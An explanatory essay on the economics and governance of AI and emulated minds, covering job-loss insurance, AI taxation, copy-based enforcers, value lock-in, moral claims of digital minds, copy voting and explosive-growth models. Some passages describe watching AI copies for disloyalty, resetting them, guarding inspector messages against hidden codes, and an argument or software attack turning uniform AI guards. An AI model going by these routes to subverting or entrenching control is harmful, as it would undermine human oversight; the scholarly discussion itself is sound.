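One remedy is to give everyone a share before wages fall. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe three ways to do this. A government can set up a sovereign wealth fund to buy AI shares on the public's behalf. It can also ensure that individuals own such shares themselves, a policy called Universal Basic Capital. AI companies can sign a windfall clause, a voluntary promise to give away part of any exceptionally large profits.

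The fund and the individual shares need money early, while AI companies are still affordable. A windfall clause needs no public money, but it depends on companies keeping their promise when doing so becomes expensive. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the income it earns. To do this, a government would have to own the computers or tax their owners.

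Hanson's proposal, which he calls insurance, works through ordinary financial markets. A seller takes a share in a global index fund and splits it into two tickets. The "job-loss" ticket turns into the share if automation suddenly takes most jobs before a set date, and the "no-loss" ticket turns into the share if that doesn't happen by then. Workers buy job-loss tickets. Investors buy no-loss tickets for less than the price of a whole share and profit if the job loss doesn't happen. The seller takes no risk because exactly one ticket pays out.

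Suppose the share costs $100 and the job-loss ticket costs $10. A worker who spends $3,000 gets 300 tickets. If robots take most jobs, she receives shares worth $30,000 at today's prices, and perhaps far more if AI has raised profits. If they don't, she loses the $3,000. As the date approaches, she can switch to tickets with a later date. The ticket prices would also provide a running estimate of the chance of mass job loss.

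The plan needs regulators to allow the tickets and investors to buy the other half. It also needs an exact definition of the event. Hanson suggests defining this as a drop in the share of people in the labor force from more than 35 percent to less than 10 percent within ten years. A fall from 60 percent to 20 percent over two decades would ruin many families but wouldn't trigger a payout under that definition.

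Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1 percent yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, but that would pay out only about one year's pay. Replacing the wage permanently would take $600,000 invested at a 5 percent return, and insuring that amount would cost $6,000 a year. The insurance would be much cheaper if shares were sure to rise sharply when the jobs disappeared. Someone with no savings would probably need an employer or a city to buy the insurance, as Hanson suggests.

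### Who would pay the taxes

Taxes could help support people who never bought shares. Early on, taxes on workers whom AI has made richer could support those it has made poorer. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a tax on the pay of people who build AI can leave every group of workers better off than before AI. The tax rate rises at first and later falls as the economy grows if the aim is only to protect replaced workers' old standard of living, but it has to keep rising if everyone is to gain equally. Where one company has a monopoly on AI, a tax on its profits raises too little at first but enough later.

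Once wages make up only a small part of income, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing what people spend. A permanent 25 percent sales tax has the same effect as taking 20 percent of wages and 20 percent of the wealth people already hold. People who live on old fortunes therefore pay it too, and it does not discourage saving. The table shows their assessments of the main options, which concern designed AI.

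| Tax | Who pays | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Sales tax, including on AI and robot services sold to households | People who spend | When wages have shrunk but people still consume most output |
| Tax on land, radio spectrum and monopoly profits | Owners, who cannot avoid it by producing less | At every stage |
| Tax on owning chips or robots | Investors, who then build fewer | Mainly when AI systems use most output themselves |
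| Yearly tax on an AI system's capital | The AI system or an owner who reinvests almost everything | When sales taxes no longer reach most output |

Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital to harvesting a growing tree, because taking too much now leaves less for later. In their simplest model, the best rate is about 4 percent a year and depends on how patient people are, not on how fast AI grows. Under different assumptions about people's willingness to wait, and with capital growing 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate rises to about 11 percent. At either rate, the government must still be able to collect the tax from the owners of AI, or from AI systems that control their own wealth.

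A tax on emulated copies could support displaced workers, but the copies could be much poorer than the people they supported. The emulated lawyer described earlier costs $5,000 a year to run and agrees to be copied for $6,000. A 10 percent tax on her pay would take $600 of the $1,000 left after her running cost, and the money might go to a retired human who receives $50,000 a year in dividends. In time the lawyer would refuse to make more copies for $6,000, and clients would have to pay about $6,667 to hire one. The tax would then fall mainly on clients, but the copies already working would have borne it first.

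Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias that a tax system based only on income would move money from humans to emulations, because a typical emulation would have less money than the poorest human. It could also move money from people with a few well-off copies to huge copy families whose members were each poor. Taxing each family on its total wealth would avoid this, but governments have rarely taxed families for having many members. Officials might instead adjust for emulations' low living costs. Hanson warns that they might then encourage or even require humans who receive aid to become emulations, because emulations are cheaper to support.

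Copies of today's AI systems have no income of their own, so a tax on them falls on the companies that own them or the customers who use them.

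## The view that copying must be governed, and what copies would be owed

A tax on copies works only if a government can find the copies and make their owners pay. Shulman, Bostrom and Karnofsky think copying could change who governs, because a person who can copy a loyal mind needs fewer allies. They also ask what a society would owe the copies, since a rule that protects humans might wrong a much larger number of digital minds.

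### Copies as one loyal body

A ruler today depends on soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order. Shulman argued in 2010 that copying could end this dependence. Suppose a government finds a promising officer and saves the state of her mind. It tests thousands of her copies in staged emergencies, watches their software for signs of disloyalty, and staffs its army, police and civil service with the version that passes. After a short time, it replaces each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state, before experience can change the copy's loyalties. The government could afford to assign one copy to every other resident.

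Shulman calls a group of related copies a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for its aims. Such a group might accept a war that nobody else would. For example, a surprise attack might destroy an enemy completely but provoke retaliation that would kill 90 percent of the attacker's own population. People who care about their own survival would see a 90 percent chance of death, while members of a superorganism would see losses they could soon replace with new hardware.

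He expects competition to produce these groups even if no ruler plans them. Their members would willingly work as short-lived copies, which he thinks might multiply output severalfold, and would take part in training experiments that most of them would not survive. Such a group can also limit its own copying without a court's intervention, which keeps its wages high enough to pay for more experiments. A country that banned all this would fall behind. If its economy doubled every two months and a rival's, starting at the same size, doubled every month, the rival's would be 64 times as large after a year.

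Hanson replied in his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain and achieve less than Shulman supposes. Members of a team or firm often share values closely, but citizens of a nation share them much less, and people with identical aims can still coordinate badly. A group that keeps returning to one saved mind also gives up a lot of innovation, because it loses most of what its copies learn in different jobs. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains anyway. A copy could agree before it exists to end when it can no longer pay for its hardware, even if it isn't devoted to its family of copies. He expects copying to make organizations somewhat larger, but still far smaller than a civilization.

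This is convincing for businesses, which have to keep learning from their customers, but less so for a palace guard. A dictator may gladly accept guards who never learn anything new if they also never change sides. But because the guards are uniform, an argument or a software attack that turns one of them would probably turn them all.

Designed AI might form such groups more easily than emulations. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that copies will share a goal, such as protecting the constitution, if the goal does not refer to whoever holds it. Copies that each want to stay alive may instead fight over the last machine they can run on. Prison would not deter members who are willing to die for the group, so a court would have to threaten the group's goals or punish whoever created it. Bostrom and Shulman want AI armies and police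 forces to exist only under the joint control of several parts of society.

### What unchecked competition could remove

Bostrom has also warned of the opposite danger, a world in which nobody is in charge. In his 2004 essay on human evolution, he argued that competition might eliminate happiness, humor and even conscious experience if minds without them got more done. Emulations could hand one mental task after another to specialized software that did it better, until no conscious minds remained.

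Shulman describes how competition could force people to accept changes to their minds that they oppose. Suppose a family of copies living near subsistence raises its output by 5 percent by making a risky change to its members' minds. It can then outbid other families for hardware. The others must make the same change or lose their machines, even if everyone believes it may drive copies insane or alter what they care about.

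In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. He argues that three things could in principle prevent this: a world government, strong agreements among many countries, or a large military advantage for defenders, which would let a society fall behind without being conquered.

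Shulman thinks copies could make agreements between countries easier to enforce. Two governments that distrust each other might form inspection teams that include copies loyal to each side. The teams would look for forbidden weapons or experiments and send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to hide codes in them. The inspectors would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so neither side could use what they had seen to plan an attack.

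Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals could also build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces a treaty between them. To reduce the risk of hidden tricks, the less skilled side could design it and the more skilled side could inspect it. This fails if the less skilled side cannot build a capable enough system. It is also unclear whether such tools would help rivals agree on terms.

### Lock-in, for tyranny or for rights

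Enforcers who never change their minds could also keep a tyrant in power. Karnofsky argues that digital people would make lock-in possible, meaning that a ruler, a set of values or an institution could last indefinitely. Dictators have always lost power eventually, partly because they die, new generations want something else, and no government can watch everything. A digital ruler and population need not age. Whoever controls the servers could watch everyone on them and program the virtual world to reset whenever someone is about to change who rules. Outsiders could still destroy the servers, but they might have to cross light-years of space to reach them.

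The same method could ensure that no dictator ever takes power or that everyone keeps certain basic rights. Karnofsky thinks it is essential to protect digital people's rights early. If anyone who owned a server could run whomever they liked on it, they could force copies to work or use them in experiments.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that designed AI with general human-level abilities could also make lock-in possible. They think institutions built on it could pursue a fixed set of values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes one way to do this. Leaders would write a constitution, give an AI the goal and the power to enforce it, store copies of the AI's weights in several places, and reload the original as a check.

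Comparing stored copies can make accidental change very rare. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of damage in a year, independent of the others. With three copies, the chance that at least two are damaged is about 0.03 percent, and if only one is damaged, it can be repaired from the other two. But the copies would also preserve any mistake in the original constitution.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point of his own case because war between societies could keep toppling regimes that fully controlled their own people. That threat might disappear if one power got too far ahead to have rivals, if the major powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space turned out to be easier to defend than to attack. He also argues that the chance of lock-in accumulates over time, because a free society has to keep rejecting it, while a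 society that chooses it may never get to reconsider. A 1 percent chance per decade of choosing it would add up to 63 percent over a thousand years.

Some permanence might be worth having. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if revolutions and wars come as often per year of digital minds' experience as they have per year of human history, a human would have to survive far too many of them. At one revolution per century of experience, a society running at a thousand times human speed would have ten every calendar year. They still advise against making many permanent choices early, especially choices that remove the wish to reverse them.

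### Would limits on copying hold?

Hanson argued in 1994 that banning emulations would only delay them. Without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would develop them anyway. Even under a world government, people might copy minds secretly and use encryption to hide them.

Hanson also thought delay would be harmful, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. If hardware halves in price every two years, the first investors after a ten-year ban could run 32 times as many copies for the same money. Wages would then fall more suddenly, the first few copy families would have a larger lead over latecomers, and the shock would be more likely to cause wars. He preferred to tax copies and let them live and trade among humans, since segregated groups are more likely to revolt.

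If people can hide copies, enforcing a limit on copying would require inspecting computers all over the world. Bostrom and Shulman accept this, and argue that society will need to monitor privately owned computers anyway, because someone could secretly create, imprison or kill a mind inside one. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector whose code anyone can read. It would report whether it had found a crime, then erase its memory of the inspection. This would do little to protect people in a dictatorship, where the ruler decides what counts as a crime.

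Hanson's argument about delay applies best to a ban that eventually collapses. It is weaker against a law that permits emulation but limits how many copies anyone may make. A government could also enforce some limits without searching for hidden minds. A copy has to come forward to vote or claim public support, so the government could refuse both to copies made without permission.

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on reproduction by imagining that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Any country with a welfare system would probably restrict this, perhaps with quotas or by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. If a copy cost $5,000 a year to run and the law required ten years' costs in advance, one copy would need a bond of $50,000 and a million copies would need $50 billion. That would prevent most mass copying,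 but the rich could still make far more copies than the poor.

### Minds that gain more from the same resources

A government that limits copying also has to decide what it owes the copies that exist. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. David Mathers notes in his response, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, that someone could accept this principle and still believe we owe digital minds nothing, by holding that only living neurons can produce consciousness.

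If digital minds count morally, some might have stronger claims than humans. Shulman and Bostrom call a mind a super-beneficiary if it turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a similar being, which he called a utility monster. He meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most total well-being. If the monster always gains more from a meal than anyone else loses by going without, utilitarianism seems to require giving it all the food.

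A digital mind could become a super-beneficiary just by needing few resources. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, as Shulman and Bostrom suppose, the digital minds would get 120 times as much life from it. A mind with money could also buy faster hardware and have centuries of experience in a few years.

Engineers might remove the boredom that makes human pleasures fade, or create pleasures as intense as the worst pain. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that evolution did not produce such intense pleasures because an animal can lose its whole future in a few moments in a fire, but cannot gain nearly as much from a single meal. If well-being means getting what one wants, a designer could build a mind whose only wish is that someone press a certain red button once.

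A large population can have a large total claim even if its members aren't especially good at turning resources into well-being. Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds, and all of them get the same well-being from the same resources. No digital mind is a super-beneficiary, yet together the digital minds have a thousand times as much at stake as the humans. Mathers points out that Shulman and Bostrom blur this distinction when they list fast reproduction as a way to become a super-beneficiary.

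Mathers also finds little evidence in their paper that digital minds would be cheaper to support than humans. At the chip rents given earlier, matching a human brain would cost far more than most people live on. The claim therefore holds only if hardware gets cheaper or digital minds need much less computing than a brain.

He also doubts that one mind's greatest pleasure could be more intense than another's. A mind that never tired of one pleasure might repeat it forever and never look for friendship or knowledge. These objections weaken the case for super-beneficiaries but do not affect the argument from numbers.

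### A small share of a much larger total

A simple utilitarian would give everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. The compromise would give up only a ten-thousandth of the value of the utilitarian's best outcome, and humans could still become richer if digital minds increased total resources enough.

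To see how large, suppose 8 billion people now share an output of $100 trillion a year, or $12,500 each. The table shows what 0.01 percent of output would give them as output grew.

| Growth in total output | Humans' total income | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | $10 trillion | $1,250 |
| 10,000-fold | $100 trillion | $12,500 |
| 1 million-fold | $10 quadrillion | $1.25 million |

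Under the compromise, humans break even once output has grown 10,000-fold. An economy that doubled every month would reach that point in just over 13 months, but one that doubled every 20 years would take about 266 years. If the compromise took effect too early, it would ruin people.

It also cannot apply to every resource separately. If each hectare fed five people, 0.01 percent of the Earth's land would feed only about 7.5 million. Humans would have to keep much more of the Earth and accept a small share of all resources, including those in space, where Bostrom and Shulman expect the overwhelming majority of future resources to be. In 2023 they suggested that humanity might control about 10 percent of all accessible resources, though they thought the case for this weaker than the case for guaranteeing everyone an extremely good life.

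Shulman and Bostrom estimate that humans might find the compromise at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything. Mathers objects that they never explain this figure. He guesses they are assuming that extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich, but the result depends on how quickly its value falls as wealth grows.

Suppose each tenfold increase in income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If output grew a million-fold, people who kept everything would gain six steps, while people under the compromise would gain two, or a third as much. Output would have to grow by a factor of 10^40 for the compromise to provide 90 percent of the gain. The 90 percent figure is therefore reasonable only if well-being almost stops rising above some level of wealth. Mathers notes that Bostrom has elsewhere doubted this, because future technology might give humans expensive new ways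 to live better. Even so, the compromise would make people a hundred times richer in the million-fold case, which should appeal to anyone who might otherwise end up with nothing.

The bargain would be hard to maintain, because digital minds would soon outnumber the humans it protected. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it. They compare this to the expensive support societies give to the elderly, the disabled and the British royal family. But they also ask whether it is wrong to design a mind to consent. In 2023 they warned that even informed consent may not protect digital minds if employers mostly copy the compliant ones.

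Public support could cause conflict much sooner. If a government divided $100 trillion equally among 8 billion people, each would receive $12,500. If a trillion digital minds joined them, each would receive about $99, which might be enough to run a very cheap digital mind but would not feed a human. Mathers answers that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people extra because they need more, and few people consider this unfair. He is right about fairness, but a government that paid every mind what it needed would still run out of money if anyone could create more minds to claim support. A generous system would therefore have to limit either copying or the number of copies that can claim support.

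### One voter, a million copies

Copies could overwhelm an election even faster than they could overwhelm a budget. Suppose 10 million people plan to vote, and one candidate leads by 5.1 million to 4.9 million. The night before, a supporter of the other candidate makes a million copies of herself, and her candidate wins by 5.9 million to 5.1 million. At $5,000 a year each, the copies cost about $13.7 million to run for a day, or less than $14 per vote. She can end them as soon as the polls close. If both sides did this, the one that could rent more hardware would win.

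A minimum voting age would help only if the law measured age in calendar years, because a copy running at a thousand times human speed would live through 18 years in less than a week.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of minds. The table compares the main options.

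| Rule | Votes gained by making a million copies | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per running mind | A million | Money buys elections |
| A person and her copies share one vote | None | Copies who have lived apart for decades have almost no say |
| One vote per copy family | None | A family of a billion counts the same as one human |
| Votes weighted by speed | A million, if the copies run at human speed | Rich minds can also buy votes by running faster |
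| Equal votes, with limits on copying | As many as the law allows | Whoever sets the limits can shape the electorate |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a shared vote, in which each of a million copies would have about a millionth of a vote and could cast it independently. A family vote would instead require members to agree or to outvote one another. Hanson observed in 1994 that large copy families would have obvious candidates to represent them in a legislature. But if copies of a thousand people did most of the world's work, their families would have only a thousand votes, and so almost no influence, against 8 billion human voters. Families of designed AIs would also be hard to define, because a developer could train a thousand slightly different models and claim a vote for each.

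One argument for weighting votes by speed is that faster minds experience more time under each government. At a thousand times human speed, a four-year term would feel like 4,000 years. But running one such mind with 1,000 votes would cost about as much as running 1,000 copies with one vote each, so votes would be just as easy to buy.

Having copies share one vote seems the most practical place to start, because it removes the reason to make copies before an election. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that a state could limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies even if those copies had the same moral status as everyone else. Such rules would be much harder to defend once most of the people living under them were copies.

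### Do identical copies count once or many times?

Counting claims becomes harder when copies live exactly the same life. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) imagines that doctors can scan the brains of dying people and continue their lives inside a computer cut off from the outside world. The doctors could run the life of one woman, Alice, a billion times, or run a billion different people once each. Alice's lives would be identical, and no copy would know about the others. Repeating Alice would probably be cheaper because it would need only one scan.

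Bostrom and Shulman hold that, other things being equal, two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If good experience is what matters, a billion runs of the same good life are worth a billion times as much as one. The person living that life would not tire of the repetition, since each run is new to her.

Kent, by contrast, finds it hard to escape the intuition that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people. He would be glad of an extra year of life, but not much more grateful if someone promised to run exactly the same year again. One might conclude that repeated lives are worth less than different ones, or worth nothing.

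One argument that repeated runs add nothing is that it is hard to say what counts as a separate run. Someone could regard each wire in a computer as several thinner wires side by side and so count one computer as several, but it would be strange if counting this way multiplied Alice's well-being.

Tiny differences between lives would not settle whether repeats count. Kent reasons that if an exact repeat of Alice's life adds nothing, a repeat in which one spot briefly looks a different shade can add almost nothing. Someone would then have to decide how different two lives must be before both count fully, and a badly chosen rule might count some ordinary people for less because their lives are alike. But if repeats count fully, an AI told to create as many good lives as possible might find the good life that takes the fewest resources to run and repeat it everywhere.

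Kent's example involves happy lives, and the idea that repeats add nothing is much less believable for suffering. It would mean that someone who had tortured one copy could run the same torture a million more times without doing further harm. Most working copies would not raise this problem, because an engineer's copies begin to differ as soon as they start different jobs. A cautious government could protect every copy from cruelty without giving anyone extra votes or money for making more copies.

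### What experts, companies and lawmakers have done so far

In the 2025 survey *Futures with Digital Minds*, the median estimate among 67 experts was a 90 percent chance that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. The experts gave a 20 percent chance that such a computer will exist by 2030 and a 65 percent chance that one will exist by 2100. Many expected that within a decade of the first one, digital minds could together have as much capacity for well-being as billions of humans. Some of the experts study digital minds for a living, so they may take the possibility more seriously than most people do.

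Bostrom and Shulman recommended in 2023 that developers store enough information about their most advanced systems to rebuild them later. They suggested budgeting about 0.1 percent of a system's running cost for this. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its publicly released models covers part of the recommendation, but Bostrom and Shulman would prefer that developers save the full state of every run when it ends. They also wanted at least the largest AI organizations to appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds. At the time, they considered it too early to call for government regulation.

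Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. If someone emulated a Utah resident, a court might have to decide whether the emulation was an AI or still the resident.

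## Whether economic history points to another jump in growth

Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double about every month, while the world economy now doubles about every two decades. His case for such fast growth rests partly on history. Growth has sped up enormously at least twice, with farming and with industry, and another jump of the same relative size would cut the doubling time to weeks. This argument does not depend on what causes the jump, so it applies equally to emulations and designed AI.

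### Three growth modes in two million years

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits a formula to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who calculated them from population. Until recently nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so twice as many people meant about twice as much output. Hanson replaced De Long's figures for before 10,000 BC with two newer population estimates.

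The formula combines three growth modes, which are long periods of roughly constant growth, each tied to one way of living. Each mode grows at its own steady rate from the beginning. Farming starts as a tiny part of the economy and takes over only because it grows faster than hunting.

| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became the largest part | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
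| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

Hanson used the increase in animal brain size as the growth mode before hunting, because an economy of humanlike creatures could not begin until brains reached human size. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years.

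If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the three factors in the table, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million-fold in a year. To estimate when the industrial mode would end, Hanson assumed that it would last for as many doublings as an earlier mode. Different ways of counting the doublings gave 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120, and the first two had already passed when he wrote.

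### Why farming arrives sharply and industry gradually

Hanson combined the modes two at a time with this formula:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the size of the old mode, y is the size of the new one, and a sets how suddenly the economy moves from one to the other. If a is 1, output is the sum of the two. If a is very large, output equals whichever mode is bigger, so the economy switches almost at once. If a is close to zero, the change is very slow.

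The formula implies that the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with the new mode weighted by y^a ÷ (x^a + y^a). For the move to farming, the best fit is a = 2.4, which gives farming a weight of 16 percent when it is half the size of hunting and 84 percent when it is twice the size. Growing from half the size to twice the size takes farming only two doublings, or about 1,800 years.

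For the move to industry, the best fit is a = 0.094. The same shift from 16 to 84 percent then takes about 51 doublings of the industrial mode, or roughly 320 years, from about 1860 to 2180. That is faster in calendar time but very gradual for a mode that doubles every 6.3 years. Hanson suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labor, so farming replaced hunting, while industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

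The numbers above come from the May 2000 version on Hanson's website. The abstract of his December 2000 version describes the same three modes and the same contrast between the two transitions. It gives the next doubling time in days, rather than weeks as in the May abstract, but adds that the data only "weakly suggests" this. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* quotes a 2000 version that puts the doubling time at two weeks or less. These differences are much smaller than the change since June 1998, when Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list, gave a range of one month to four years.

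### How well the forecast has held up

Because 2020 is the midpoint of a slow transition, the formula implies a doubling time of about 14 years in 2000 and 12 years in 2026, not yet 6.3 years. A 12-year doubling time means growth of nearly 6 percent this year. The IMF's October forecast, reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), was 3.1 percent for 2026, after 3.5 percent in 2025. At those rates, output doubles every 20 to 23 years.

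The gap reflects more than one bad year. The formula implies that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold from 2000 to 2019, but it only doubled. In a 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson still thought the economy was slowly approaching the six-year doubling time, but it has since moved away from it.

Hanson ran a similar check using only the data up to 1900. The model predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. The estimated doubling time for industry hardly changed, at 6.4 years, while the date when industry would become the largest part moved from 2020 to 2060. He concluded that the model predicts growth rates better than dates. The record since 2000 suggests that it does not predict growth rates very well either.

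The short doubling time also depends on which formula he chose. A sum of four growing terms has the same number of adjustable parameters and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent compared with 1.7 percent for his formula. The sum splits the rise of industry into two steps, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. Those steps are much smaller than the jumps in the table, so the next doubling time could be anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

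Either way, the forecast rests on very few events. The three factors in Hanson's preferred model are similar, but one compares an economy with the size of animal brains. Only the other two are jumps from one kind of human economy to another, and two are too few to show how much a third might differ.

The early data are weaker still. Hanson has only two estimates from before 10,000 BC: 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million in about 750,000 BC. These alone imply that the population doubled every 221,000 years, almost exactly the figure in his table, so fitting the formula added little to those two guesses.

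In a later post on Overcoming Bias, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" and proposed another test. His model predicts that growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in behavior 50,000 years ago. He cited finds that fit this, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden revolution. But Hanson also expects farming to have arrived about as smoothly as industry, which is hard to reconcile with the sharp transition in his paper, and people who reject separate growth modes would also predict smooth acceleration.

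### The rival reading: one accelerating curve

Economic growth may have reinforced itself all along, rather than passing through separate modes. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and in a poor society more output keeps more people alive to have ideas. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used this loop to explain why the growth rate seemed to rise in proportion to the human population.

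Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the idea its most careful statistical form. At its core is the equation

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, growth keeps accelerating, and output becomes infinite at a definite date. Using estimates back to 10,000 BC, Roodman found a B of 0.55, so each doubling of output makes growth about 1.5 times faster. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9, and infinitely many doublings fit into 63 years.

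Roodman also added random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by a thousand years. An explosion is still all but certain in his model, with a median date of 2047. Because physics rules out infinite output, he reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He thinks it could speed up greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it needs.

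Curves like this have failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. In Hanson's paper, the best simple curve of this kind reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, far larger than the error of his growth modes.

Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth gives a good explanation for the failure. The loop broke in about 1880, when richer people began to have fewer children. More output no longer meant more people, so growth stopped accelerating soon afterward. If that is right, Roodman's curve no longer describes the economy, and it won't again unless something else starts turning output into minds.

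Slow growth may also tend to persist. One participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* points out that Roodman's model ignores this tendency, and guesses that accounting for it would delay the growth explosion by at least 20 to 40 years.

### Garfinkel's doubts and Christiano's reply

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) checked the sources of the premodern numbers and found little support for an accelerating curve. For example, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. De Long used the same population series as Kremer, and Hanson used De Long's, so the problem also affects Hanson's farming mode.

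Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological data, such as population estimates from radiocarbon dates. The best-grounded datasets were, if anything, slightly at odds with Kremer's pattern. He found that Kremer's model may no longer predict accelerating growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from newer data, and that it probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. He is confident only that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. A single transition explains that rise at least as well as a long-running acceleration does, and gives little reason to expect another.

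He mainly disputed Kremer's claim that growth rises in proportion to size, which means a B of 1. Evidence against that claim is weaker evidence against Roodman's figure of 0.55, and any B above zero leads to an explosion if nothing interrupts growth.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very unreliable. Growth in that period looks faster than in the ten thousand years before it, but that comparison could change if the population estimate for the year 1 is off by a factor of 1.5, and the real error may be larger. He agreed that losing this evidence should make everyone less certain.

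He denied that it favors separate growth modes. Three steady modes have more adjustable parameters than one curve, so they ought to fit better, yet they fit the relatively good data since 1500 very poorly because growth kept rising. He also argued that the main reason to believe in separate revolutions is historians' impressions, which are no more reliable than the population figures Garfinkel rejects. He did not trust radiocarbon dates to track population among people whose way of life was changing.

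Christiano also conceded that decades of slow growth are unexpected under the accelerating curve, though he thought they were unexpected under Hanson's model too. He granted that farming could have caused a real jump, because the food people grow can increase steadily while the food they find does not.

The existing data can't settle the disagreement between Garfinkel and Christiano. Garfinkel argues persuasively that growth rates before about 1500 are too uncertain to extrapolate from, but Christiano is right that this uncertainty doesn't justify confidence that growth will stay steady. Karnofsky points out that either pattern of past growth, if it continued, would bring dramatic acceleration this century. He admits that we have no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern, and that his case would be somewhat weaker without a record of continuous acceleration.

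### Factories that can make workers

A stronger reason to expect faster growth is that digital workers could multiply as fast as factories make hardware, so an economy could spend its output on more of everything it needs to produce, including workers. This argument does not depend on estimates of ancient populations.

Suppose duplicating all the workers and machines in a small economy would cost $100, and they produce $50 of output a year. If the owners invest 20 percent of output, they can add $10 worth of new workers and machines, so the economy grows 10 percent a year. If cheaper chips cut the cost of duplicating everything to $33, the same $10 investment makes the economy grow 30 percent a year.

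Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, made this calculation for designed AI that can do any human job, using figures for the American economy. They call growth explosive above 30 percent a year, which means a doubling in about 2.6 years. In their model, with no improvement in technology, growth passes that mark if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people invest. They took 10^15 operations a second as the best guess for what a brain does. At the hardware prices they used, an AI worker with that much computing power costs about $15,000. People would then have to invest about 20 percent of output, which is ordinary for a rich country.

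The result depends heavily on how much computing a worker needs. The table applies their formula to other estimates. The last column uses their assumption that hardware prices halve every two and a half years.

| Operations a second per worker | Cost of one AI worker | Share of output to invest for 30 percent growth | Years until investing 20 percent is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13, Bara's upper estimate for GPT-4 | $150 | 1 percent | 0 |
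| 10^15, best guess for a brain | $15,000 | 20 percent | 0 |
| 10^16, a higher estimate | $150,000 | 100 percent | 8 |
| 10^18, the top of Restrepo's range | $15 million | Impossible | 25 |

At 10^16 operations a second, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output would grow by about 6 percent a year, roughly twice as fast as today. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case until hardware gets cheaper. Emulations would probably need even cheaper hardware than designed AI, because modeling every cell in a brain may take far more computing than doing the brain's useful work in some other way.

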